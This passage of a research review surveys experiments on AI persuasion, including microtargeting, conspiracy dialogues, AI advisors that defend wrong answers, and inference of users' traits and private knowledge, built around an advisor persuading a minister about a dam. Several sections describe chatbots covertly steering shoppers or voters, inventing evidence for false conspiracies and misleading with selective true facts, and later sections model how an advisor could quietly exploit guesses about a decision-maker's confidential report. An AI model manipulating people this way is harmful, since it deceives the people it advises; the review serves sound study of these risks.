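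Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also relied on ratings. They had GPT-3 and ChatGPT reword real political ads for people high or low in openness to experience, and showed each model's versions to about 800 British participants. With ChatGPT's versions, each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and ad lowered the rating by 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04). With GPT-3's, the effect was 0.01 and not quite significant. The original ads had shown a larger matching effect of 0.07 to 0.08. Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter when a campaign reaches very many people, but this applies less to an advisor trying to persuade one official.

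In a letter responding to the null result, Teeny and Matz argued that GPT-4 hadn't personalised its messages enough, and that simple demographic facts were a poor substitute for the psychological traits used in their own work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted the first point, since readers had noticed the tailoring only slightly. They disputed the second, replying that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns can obtain this information. They also pointed out that they had measured changes in attitude directly, which several of the studies cited against them had not. Both sides agreed that one null result didn't show that tailoring by AI can't work.

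How much this difference in measurement matters depends on how well ratings predict persuasion. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation in attitudes unexplained. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which changes to an AI's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

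### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. On NATO, messages based on true attributes did 4.7 points better than those based on false ones but 2.8 points worse than generic ones, and both differences are statistically significant. Most of the sub-studies by Matz and colleagues, and both of the AI tests by Simchon and colleagues, compare matched messages with mismatched ones, so they can't separate any benefit of good tailoring from the harm of bad tailoring. An advisor deciding whether to use what it knows about a minister needs to know how tailored messages compare with generic ones.

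The results also look further apart than they are because they are reported on different scales. An 81 percent rise in odds takes a 50 percent chance to 64 percent and a 10 percent chance to 17 percent. In a simpler analysis of the same debates, tailored GPT-4 gained 0.36 points over human opponents on the five-point scale, or 9 percent of the scale's length.

In the comparison that isolates personal data, the corrected odds ratio of 1.487 is equivalent, by a standard formula, to 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate of 0.43 points on a 0 to 100 opinion scale is about 0.02 standard deviations, if opinions on that scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points. The first estimate is more than ten times the second, but its interval includes the second, so the two experiments are compatible. The larger experiment is far more precise.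 *Tailored Truths* (2025) compared several kinds of AI persuader on only 33 participants, so it could hardly have detected effects of this size.

Whether the model sends a single message or holds a conversation could also matter. The single-message experiment found no benefit from personal data, though such data might seem most useful there because the message can only draw on information the model has beforehand. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger British experiment, GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in conversation than in a static message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points more persuasive. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of responding to the person from the effect of having room for more claims.

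Finally, people may respond differently when a question has a right answer, as when a minister must decide whether a dam is sound enough to approve. Most of these experiments ask for opinions on policies or ratings of advertisements, so no outcome can show that the persuader was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the models' claims were true, but not whether participants' beliefs became more accurate.

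### Later trials, and what they varied

Newer experiments use stronger models and measure behaviour more often, but few isolate the effect of tailoring. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) is one that does. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six short appeals from cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by people. The appeals were generic, tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone quite different. Participants could keep a real bonus of ten cents or share it among the charities. The second experiment found a gain from accurate tailoring, and the first found a penalty for false tailoring. As with the NATO messages, an appeal tailored to a different kind of reader can do worse than a generic one.

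*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines 7 studies with 17,422 participants and finds almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (a standardised difference of 0.02, P = 0.53). Only one of its 12 estimates, from the GPT-4 debates, involves personal data, so the average provides almost no evidence about tailoring.

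*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) also compared AI with human writers. Among 400 participants, the AI's personality-tailored ads did about as well as those written by people, winning 51.1 percent of preferences. Another 800 participants compared ads built on general principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and chose the AI's version 59.1 percent of the time. The AI had a larger advantage over human writers in general persuasion than in tailoring, but neither experiment compared a tailored ad with an untailored one.

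Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, personalised the text in every condition that used a model, so their trial can't isolate the effect of tailoring either. Among its 835 participants, personalised text by GPT-4 changed opinions no more than a neutral text did (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). A small model trained on persuasive arguments changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model before that training. As in the British experiment, training mattered even though every version had the same kind of personal data.

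The largest effect on behaviour comes from a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book. The figure was 26.8 percent with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2 percent (56.4 to 65.9) with a chatbot instructed to steer people towards them. Results didn't differ significantly between the five models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

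The experiment randomised the instruction to persuade, not access to personal data. Shoppers had to tell the chatbot what they liked in every chat condition, so it could always tailor its sales pitch to their tastes. The result therefore shows how much an AI can shift a choice using what it learns in an ordinary conversation, but not how much of the shift depends on that knowledge. People were also largely unaware of the persuasion. Only 22.3 percent reported any bias under the basic instruction to persuade, and 14.6 percent did when the chatbot was told to persuade covertly. Covert persuasion was less effective, at 40.7 percent, but still more effective than neutral placement.

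Political persuasion in everyday use had a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants who already used AI supplied a document in which their usual assistant described their preferences. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot slipped in arguments against the user's existing view of universal basic income whenever they fit the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.07). Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41).

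The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40 percent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A minister who asks an AI about a dam raises the subject herself, so she is more like the people in the openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues didn't randomise the preference documents, so neither figure measures how much they added to the chatbot's persuasiveness.

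### Clues to preferences are not evidence

The best estimate is that giving AI persuaders demographic and political facts about their audience makes them only slightly more persuasive. Knowing a decision-maker's preferences could still be valuable, because these facts may be poor indicators of those preferences.

A weak clue about a decision-maker's preferences can be worth much less than full knowledge of them. In the earlier example, where the dam's quality and the minister's standard are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, an advisor that knows her standard exactly can raise approval from 50 to 75 percent. Suppose the advisor knows only her party, which correctly indicates whether her standard is above or below one half in 60 percent of cases. Its best policy is to say nothing to ministers whose party suggests a low standard and reveal the quality to the others, which raises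 approval to just 52.5 percent. Even if party always indicated the correct half, approval would reach only 62.5 percent. A small gain from a weak clue is therefore to be expected even if full knowledge of her preferences would be worth a great deal.

The minister's age, party and personality might suggest that she is cautious, but they don't reveal her private evidence, such as an unfavourable engineering report. An advisor that knew her personality perfectly could therefore still send a message too weak to persuade her.

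None of these trials randomised whether an AI received evidence relevant to a question with a right answer. The meta-analysis includes a quiz experiment in which people decided whether to follow an AI's advice about the answers, but that AI had no personal data. The British experiment comes closest, because its models received people's explanations of their views. Those explanations could contain facts as well as values, and the estimate of 0.43 points doesn't separate the two. Experiments in which an AI responds to a person's stated reasons test the effect of such evidence more directly.

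## Experiments in which an AI hears a person's reasons and answers them

People who believe a conspiracy theory often know a lot about it, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that standard rebuttals fail because they don't answer the evidence a particular believer finds convincing. They had an AI reply to each person's own evidence. Several later experiments follow their design.

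### The original dialogues

The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them.
2. An AI summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. GPT-4 Turbo received the rating and the written evidence, and tried to persuade the participant that the theory was false. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated subject.
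4. After three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the theory again.

In the first of two studies, the dialogue lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation (95 percent interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). Belief fell by about a fifth of its starting level in both. In the first study, 27 percent of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Belief among people who discussed their theory had not recovered significantly after ten days or two months. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, for people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

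Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the screening rules in the paper didn't match those in the analysis, and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset, released in September 2026, has 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190. It still shows a drop in belief of about 20 percent that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

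The AI saw the reasons of everyone in the treatment group, while the control group discussed something else. The difference of 12 to 17 points therefore combines the effects of hearing relevant facts, discussing them and getting a response to one's own evidence.

### Which part of the conversation matters

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Just the facts*, using eight versions of the dialogue with 1,297 participants. The dialogue still worked when participants knew the AI wanted to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate the AI, and when the AI kept its answers short. It even worked when the AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence.

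The paper concludes that the dialogues work mainly through factual counterarguments aimed at a person's specific reasons. The version without counterevidence failed, which shows that the facts are necessary. It doesn't show that they have to be aimed at the person's reasons, because that version left out general facts about the theory as well as answers to the person's own evidence.

Comparing a dialogue with a fixed text helps isolate the effect of answering a person's reasons. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 789 Americans took part in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some discussed their theory about the attack with an AI, while others read a fact sheet about it or talked to an AI about something else. The dialogue lowered belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the alternatives. But a conversation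 can hold people's attention for longer than a fact sheet and give them more facts, so the difference may not come from the AI answering their reasons.

Other researchers have applied the method to new beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the evidence that people gave for such theories. They compared this with only telling people that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The ADL, which opposes antisemitism and supported the study, reports a lasting drop in belief and more favourable views of Jews. *Dialogues on Democracy* found that conversations tailored to people's beliefs reduced Republicans' false beliefs about the 2020 election. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues work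 even when people think the AI is human.

Answering someone's reasons can change her mind only if her belief depends on them. A researcher named Oktar told Nautilus magazine that information alone is unlikely to have a large effect on beliefs that tie people to their families, religions or political groups. Similarly, if a minister cites an engineering report against a dam but really opposes it because it would flood her constituency, an AI that refuted the report would not win her approval.

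### Arguing for false theories

In all these studies, the AI argued against beliefs that were mostly false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Each of the 3,996 participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and wrote down why they partly believed and partly doubted it. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory, and the conversation opened with the participant's own description of it. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

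The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in every row except the third.

| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
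| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o raised belief in false theories about as much when it argued for them as it lowered belief when it argued against them, unless it had to be accurate. Very large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. With the unsafeguarded model, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, and 7 percent did when it argued for it. Unlike the models in the table, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points.

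Requiring accuracy helped partly because GPT-4o then sometimes argued against the theory despite its instructions. But an AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the quarter of conversations in each of the three GPT-4o experiments where the AI's claims were most accurate, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points with the unsafeguarded model, 11.5 with the standard one and 5.1 with the one told to be accurate. Checking each claim separately would therefore not fully protect a minister.

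In the experiment with the unsafeguarded model, people rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it, and rated the AI that argued for it and the AI that argued against it as about equally unbiased.

Afterwards, the researchers told people that the AI might have misled them, and another AI corrected its false claims. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The correcting AI had the full earlier conversation and the persuader's instructions, so it could address the specific false claims. Someone who consults a second advisor without showing it the first one's messages may get a less effective correction.

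People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. After an AI argued against a theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When arguing for the theory, none of the four newest models raised that share by more than 9 points. A minister who has to defend her decision publicly may show similar caution.

### Advisors that are repeatedly wrong

Most conspiracy theories in these experiments were false, but the researchers couldn't score every belief as right or wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with correct answers, mostly about physics and probability. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on which day is it half as big as it will be on day 10?

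Participants first answered 30 such questions, choosing between two options and rating their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. The researchers assigned the advisor an answer to defend and allowed it to say false things. Over the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Participants knew only that the advisor "may not always be correct".

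The table shows how often people gave up their own answer to the fifth question after talking to an AI. "Feedback" means they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Participants' own answer to the fifth question | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
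| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, people followed an advisor that had been wrong four times about as often as one that had been right four times. The difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be due to chance. This matters for a minister because, as in the dam example, she may never learn whether a rejected project would have succeeded.

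The third of their four experiments, which provides the last two rows, comes closest to the case of a decision-maker with good evidence. Its 420 participants were on average 95 percent confident in the correct answer, and the AI always argued for the wrong one. Of those who had a conversation with the AI, 42 percent switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17 percent of those who saw only a message stating the AI's answer.

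The conversation therefore added 25 percentage points, but only part of this may come from answering people's reasons, since the short message contained no arguments. A conversational manner may also increase trust by itself. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Liao and Sundar in which people placed more trust in more conversational chatbots, even when the information was wrong.

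Jones and colleagues also classified what was said in the conversations. The AI was more likely to acknowledge the participant's point, with phrases like "that's a common thought", when it was defending a false answer. It persuaded participants less often in conversations where it acknowledged their point, and more often where it used flattery. These are only correlations, and an AI may acknowledge objections more often when someone is already hard to persuade.

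### Human advisors, track records and the truth

In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83 percent of conversations and with the human in 65 percent. These figures include conversations in which the advisor supported the participant's answer from the start. On the fifth question, the advisor never supported the participant's initial answer, and about 71 percent of people gave up that answer when the advisor was the AI, compared with 48 percent when it was a human.

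A good record helped only the AI. It persuaded people 90 percent of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 55 percent if it had been right in two. The figures for human advisors were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect an AI to perform more consistently than a person. Another possibility is that human advisors often couldn't explain the correct answers they had to defend, and so got less credit for being right.

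The evidence that a true answer helped on the fifth question was clearer for human advisors than for the AI. Humans succeeded 65 percent of the time with a true answer and 33 percent with a false one. The AI succeeded 78 percent of the time with a true answer and 63 percent with a false one, a difference that was not quite significant (P = 0.06). The experiment didn't establish that a true answer helped humans more than it helped the AI.

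How much the truth mattered also depended on how confident people were. Jones and colleagues combined the first conversations from all four experiments with the last ones from every experiment except the third, and estimated how often the AI would win a disagreement:

| Participant's first answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

Confidence in a correct answer gave people some protection, but the AI still persuaded most of them. The AI also conceded in some conversations where its false answer was hard to defend. In the sourdough example, where the starter is half its day-10 size on day 9, GPT-4.5 conceded in 54 percent of the conversations in which it had to argue for day 5. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the questions that produced the most concessions. Concessions don't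 explain why confidence protected people. When Jones and colleagues left out those conversations, the truth still mattered more to confident people, and if anything the pattern was stronger.

### Whether the advisor's access makes the difference

No study described here varies only whether an advisor can see a person's private evidence when that evidence is sound. The table shows what each study varied and what is known about the participants' evidence.

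| Study | What the researchers varied | The person's evidence | Is there a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Dialogue about the theory or about something else | Mostly mistaken | Usually |
| *Just the facts* | How the AI argued and what people knew about its purpose | Mostly mistaken | Usually |
| The Trump shooting study | Dialogue, fact sheet or unrelated chat | Mostly mistaken | Usually |
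| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | Which side the AI took, and which AI it was | Reasons for and against mostly false theories | Usually |
| Jones and colleagues, third experiment | Conversation or short message, track record, feedback | Correct answers, but nobody checked the reasons | Yes |
| Jones and colleagues, fourth experiment | AI or human advisor, track record, truth of the advice | Half of the answers correct | Yes |
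| Hackenburg and colleagues | Whether the AI received people's written reasons and other data | Not assessed | Usually not |

Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiment is the only one in the table that randomised the AI's access to written reasons. People in the comparison group could still give their reasons during the conversation, so the small gain the experiment found doesn't mean that hearing reasons is of little use to an AI.

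A direct test could use the bank example from earlier in the report. Each participant would get good or bad news about a bank, correct 70 percent of the time. An AI with the goal of getting participants to keep their money in the bank would then send each of them one message, and the researchers would randomise whether it had access to the participant's news first. Participants couldn't reply, because a reply might reveal the news to an AI that wasn't supposed to have it. If everyone behaved as in the model, 21.5 percent would withdraw their money when the AI had their news and 30.7 percent when it didn't. About 350 decisions in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Real people and AI models might produce a larger or smaller difference.

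### Correcting mistakes and explaining away good evidence

The conspiracy dialogues support an optimistic view of letting an advisor see one's evidence. People often hold false beliefs for specific reasons, and an advisor that knows those reasons can show why they are wrong. A minister with a flawed engineering report would benefit from an AI that found the flaw. Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment also gives this view some support, since half of the advice on the fifth question was true and participants' accuracy on that question rose from 50 to 61 percent. But in their first experiment, where people were unsure of their answers and half of the advice was again true, accuracy fell from 51 to 47 percent.

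The same method can remove a decision-maker's best protection. While the minister trusts her unfavourable engineering report, she will approve the dam only if the AI's "approve" message is more than nine times as likely when the dam is sound as when it is unsound. If the AI first convinces her that the report is worthless, a ratio of about 2.3 is enough.

How she should react to the AI's criticism depends on how often it would criticise a sound report. Suppose one unfavourable report in ten contains a serious mistake, and the AI always objects to those. If it objects to no others, she should discard any report it criticises. If it also objects to half of the sound ones, a criticised report has only an 18 percent chance of containing a serious mistake. If it can find a plausible objection to every unfavourable report, she learns nothing from its criticism and should trust the report as much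 as before.

She can't judge this from one conversation, however convincing the criticism sounds. She could give the AI old reports whose accuracy is now known and count how often it objects to the accurate ones. The test must include unfavourable reports on projects the AI has reason to support, because an AI that has an incentive to get dams approved may be honest about everything else.

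## Tests of whether language models can infer what a person knows

An AI can respond to the reasons a person states. If the minister keeps her engineering report to herself, the AI would have to infer from other clues that she has one and what it contains. Researchers have mostly tested easier kinds of inference. The table lists four things an AI might try to infer, from easiest to hardest.

| What the AI infers | Where the clues come from | Tests on real people |
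|---|---|---|
| A demographic trait, such as age | Topics and style that people in a group tend to share | Many |
| An opinion | Traits and other opinions that tend to go with it | Several |
| A standard of proof | Reactions to evidence of different strengths | None of those described here |
| A specific confidential fact | Very little, unless she lets something slip | Only of related tasks |

### Traits and opinions from ordinary text

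*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Staab and colleagues with the first study of such inferences by language models, published in 2023. According to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), they found that models could infer a writer's age, location and occupation from indirect clues.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested whether a language model could infer people's demographic details from their ChatGPT conversations. They collected the full histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people stated those details, and had the open model Llama 3.3 guess the details from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if every guess is right. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for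 gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For most people, the first 5 percent of their history was enough for a stable, correct guess about country or gender.

Opinions were harder. Among 212 of the Indian participants, the model scored 0.52 for how they voted in 2024, compared with 0.88 for gender.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats by their online writing. From a single text, the model scored 0.65 on a debating site and 0.62 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The Reddit score rose to 0.80 when the researchers pooled each user's writing on non-political subjects and kept only the model's most confident guesses. But they had chosen Reddit users whose comments were popular in a partisan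 forum, and whose politics may therefore be unusually easy to detect.

An AI often doesn't need to infer facts about a user because the user has already stated them. In the unfiltered ChatGPT histories, about a third of messages contained personal information, most often about work or education.

### Reading a user model inside the network

An AI might also represent something about its user without mentioning it. Researchers look for this with probes, which are simple statistical models trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to predict a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of the open model Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes were trained on artificial conversations in which language models played users of each kind. The best probes were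 right 94 to 98 percent of the time.

That accuracy is weak evidence of a user model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted the same attributes with 92 to 98 percent accuracy from counts of words and letter sequences in the conversations, without using a language model. When Garg fitted this method to conversations written by one AI and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent, so the method had relied partly on the writing style of the AI playing the user. Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model, but showing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the user's attributes.

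Probes do much worse on less artificial material. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained them on the Community Alignment Dataset, a collection of people's conversations with language models. For one of Google's Gemma models, the probes' F1 scores averaged across groups were mostly below 0.3, although probes on the later layers beat simple baselines for most attributes.

Other work examines whether a model uses what it represents about a user. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compresses what three small open models represent about a user into a single list of numbers. Probes can read 13 attributes from this list almost as well as from the models' full internal activity. The researchers also add the list back into the network to try to steer its behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for the individual neurons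 that lead from a user's remark about lifting weights to a guess at the user's gender.

To build a probe for private evidence, researchers would need many conversations with people who had read an unfavourable report and many with people who hadn't, all written in much the same way.

### MindGames: finding out by asking

An advisor that can't guess what someone knows can ask. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with a game called MindGames. A round works as follows:

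1. There are three proposals for regulating AI. Each one raises, lowers or doesn't affect safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, and the target knows five.
2. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. From what the target knows, it prefers C. If it knew everything, it would prefer B.
3. The persuader can send up to eight messages. In each, it can ask what the target knows or values, disclose facts, or both, but it can't lie about the proposals.
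4. In one example, the persuader wins by disclosing that A speeds up development and C reduces safety, because the target wants both speed and safety. If the persuader also discloses the advantages of B, the target chooses B.

The target is a bot that answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing and picks whichever proposal looks best on the facts it has. The persuader can see what the bot knows and values in the "revealed" version, but has to ask in the "hidden" version. A persuader that disclosed six facts at random would win about 7.5 percent of the time.

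OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 percent of revealed games, compared with 22 percent for human persuaders. Humans won 29 percent of hidden games, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) then tested o3, a later OpenAI model, and added human targets. Some targets role-played assigned values, and others used their own.

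| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Human | 29% | 22% |
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | Human | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | Human | 37% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the bot, o3 used information about the target well but was bad at getting it. In hidden games, it disclosed an average of 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions, while humans disclosed 2.5 and asked 6.1.

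This weakness may be easy to fix. In a small test of 20 hidden games per version, o1-preview won 60 percent when given an example of a successful game. It won 80 percent when the rules required it to choose explicitly on each turn between asking and disclosing. A company could build a similar step into an AI advisor.

When human targets had assigned values, o3 asked them only 0.4 questions per hidden game and still won about half of those games. People volunteered information that the bot wouldn't have, and they responded to arguments that wouldn't have worked on the bot. Given the same facts, the bot would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2 percent of those games. These results don't show that o3 tricked people into bad choices, because human targets never chose worse than the bot would have, judged by their assigned values, and chose better 19 percent of the time.

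The human results are less certain than the bot results. The researchers excluded many games because the target's first choice didn't match the target's values, so the 94 percent figure is based on only 18 games. When they included those games, the difference between o3's hidden and revealed scores for people with their own values was no longer significant.

MindGames is also easier than inferring the minister's evidence. The persuader already knows every fact the target could have and only needs to find out which ones the target lacks, whereas the minister's report may contain something the advisor has never come across. The bot also answers every question honestly, while a decision-maker may have reason to lie.

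Both papers tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the AI systems of late 2026. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, which is newer than o3, on a related task. The models had to move people and objects between rooms in a simulated building to give characters particular beliefs, such as the false belief that an object was still in the kitchen. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of tasks and was the only model to beat human participants. But the characters believed whatever the model had let them see, so it didn't have to discover anything they already knew, which makes the task more like the revealed version of MindGames than the hidden one.

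### Tracing beliefs through a conversation

An advisor that knows a person's beliefs may also want to predict how an argument will change them. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a simulated person for this purpose in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. The simulation represents beliefs as a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements in which the probability of one depends on the probabilities of others. For example, the belief that social media is making people stupid may depend partly on the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. Each network has a main statement and three or four related ones.

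After each message from a persuader, the simulation goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It records which beliefs each claim concerns, which way it pushes them, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The network raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs. The push is larger if the claim is more relevant or uses a style of argument that the simulated person finds convincing.
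3. A language model writes the person's reply from the updated beliefs.

GPT-5.4 rated these simulated people 81 out of 100 for how humanlike they were, about the same as real participants, who scored 80. Ordinary language models playing the same role scored about 64.

Moore and colleagues also tested how well the simulation predicted individual people. They asked 76 participants about one main statement and its related beliefs before and after a conversation, then ran the simulation from similar starting beliefs. Its average error was 14.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14.5 for the ordinary language models and 15.1 for predictions based on another participant with similar starting beliefs. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot signal because the gaps are small and the test covers only one statement.

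An error of 14 points is large compared with how far many people's beliefs move. Where the researchers tracked beliefs after every message, about half the participants ended an average of only about 4 points closer to the AI's position. The others moved a long way early on and then drifted partway back.

A persuader that just repeated "this proposition is true" or "this proposition is false" moved the ordinary language models simulating people more than GPT-5's arguments did. It moved the Bayesian simulation less. An advisor that rehearsed its arguments on an ordinary language model playing the minister might therefore choose bad ones.

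In the test on particular people, the simulation started from beliefs the participants had reported in a survey. It could include a belief about the minister's engineering report only if someone gave it information about the report or it could get that information another way.

### Standards of proof and confidential facts

Researchers could test whether an AI can infer a standard of proof by asking officials how sure they would need to be before approving a project, then having a model estimate that figure from the officials' other writing. None of the experiments above does this. MindGames comes closest, since its persuader has to discover what the target values, but the target has no threshold of certainty. An advisor could learn a standard from a person's past choices, as described earlier, but it would need to observe many of them.

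*RecQuest* (2025) measures people's knowledge of a subject with a questionnaire, then has language models estimate that knowledge from their conversations with a recommendation system. Tutoring systems similarly use dialogue to estimate which skills a student has mastered, though *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) notes that these estimates are often opaque. Both tasks concern general competence, and an AI might correctly judge that the minister understands hydrology without knowing that she received a report this morning.

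*InferPriv* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can infer a confidential fact. It shows a model a single outgoing message and asks for up to three guesses at a private attribute of the writer. The model doesn't see the writer's stored memories or a list of possible answers, and it gets no credit for repeating what the message requests. If someone asks for transport, the model has to guess the private reason behind the request. Unlike the minister's secret, which is about the dam, these secrets are about the writer.

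A test with the minister's kind of evidence would need a careful baseline, as Garg's work on probes shows. In the dam example, 62 percent of reports are unfavourable, so an AI that always guessed "unfavourable" would be right 62 percent of the time. An AI that knew whether the dam was sound could guess "favourable" if it was and "unfavourable" if it wasn't, and would be right 80 percent of the time without learning anything from the minister. Only a score above 80 percent would show that such an AI had picked up clues from her.

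### How sure the advisor needs to be

The accuracy an advisor needs depends on how it uses its guess. Suppose the advisor knows that the minister has either no report or the unfavourable one. If it wrongly assumes she has none, its ordinary message is too weak and she rejects every dam. If it wrongly assumes she has the unfavourable report, it gives her stronger evidence than she needs, and she approves about 38 percent of dams instead of 60 percent. With these numbers, the advisor does better with the stronger message once it puts the chance that she has the report above about 54 percent, so it can tailor its message quietly on a guess only slightly better than even.

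Openly answering the report is riskier. If the AI tells a minister who doesn't have the report that the engineers' worries about seepage are out of date, she learns that engineers are worried. She may also wonder whether the AI has been reading confidential files. If a wrong guess hurts the advisor four times as much as a right one helps, it should mention the report only when it is more than 80 percent sure that she has it.

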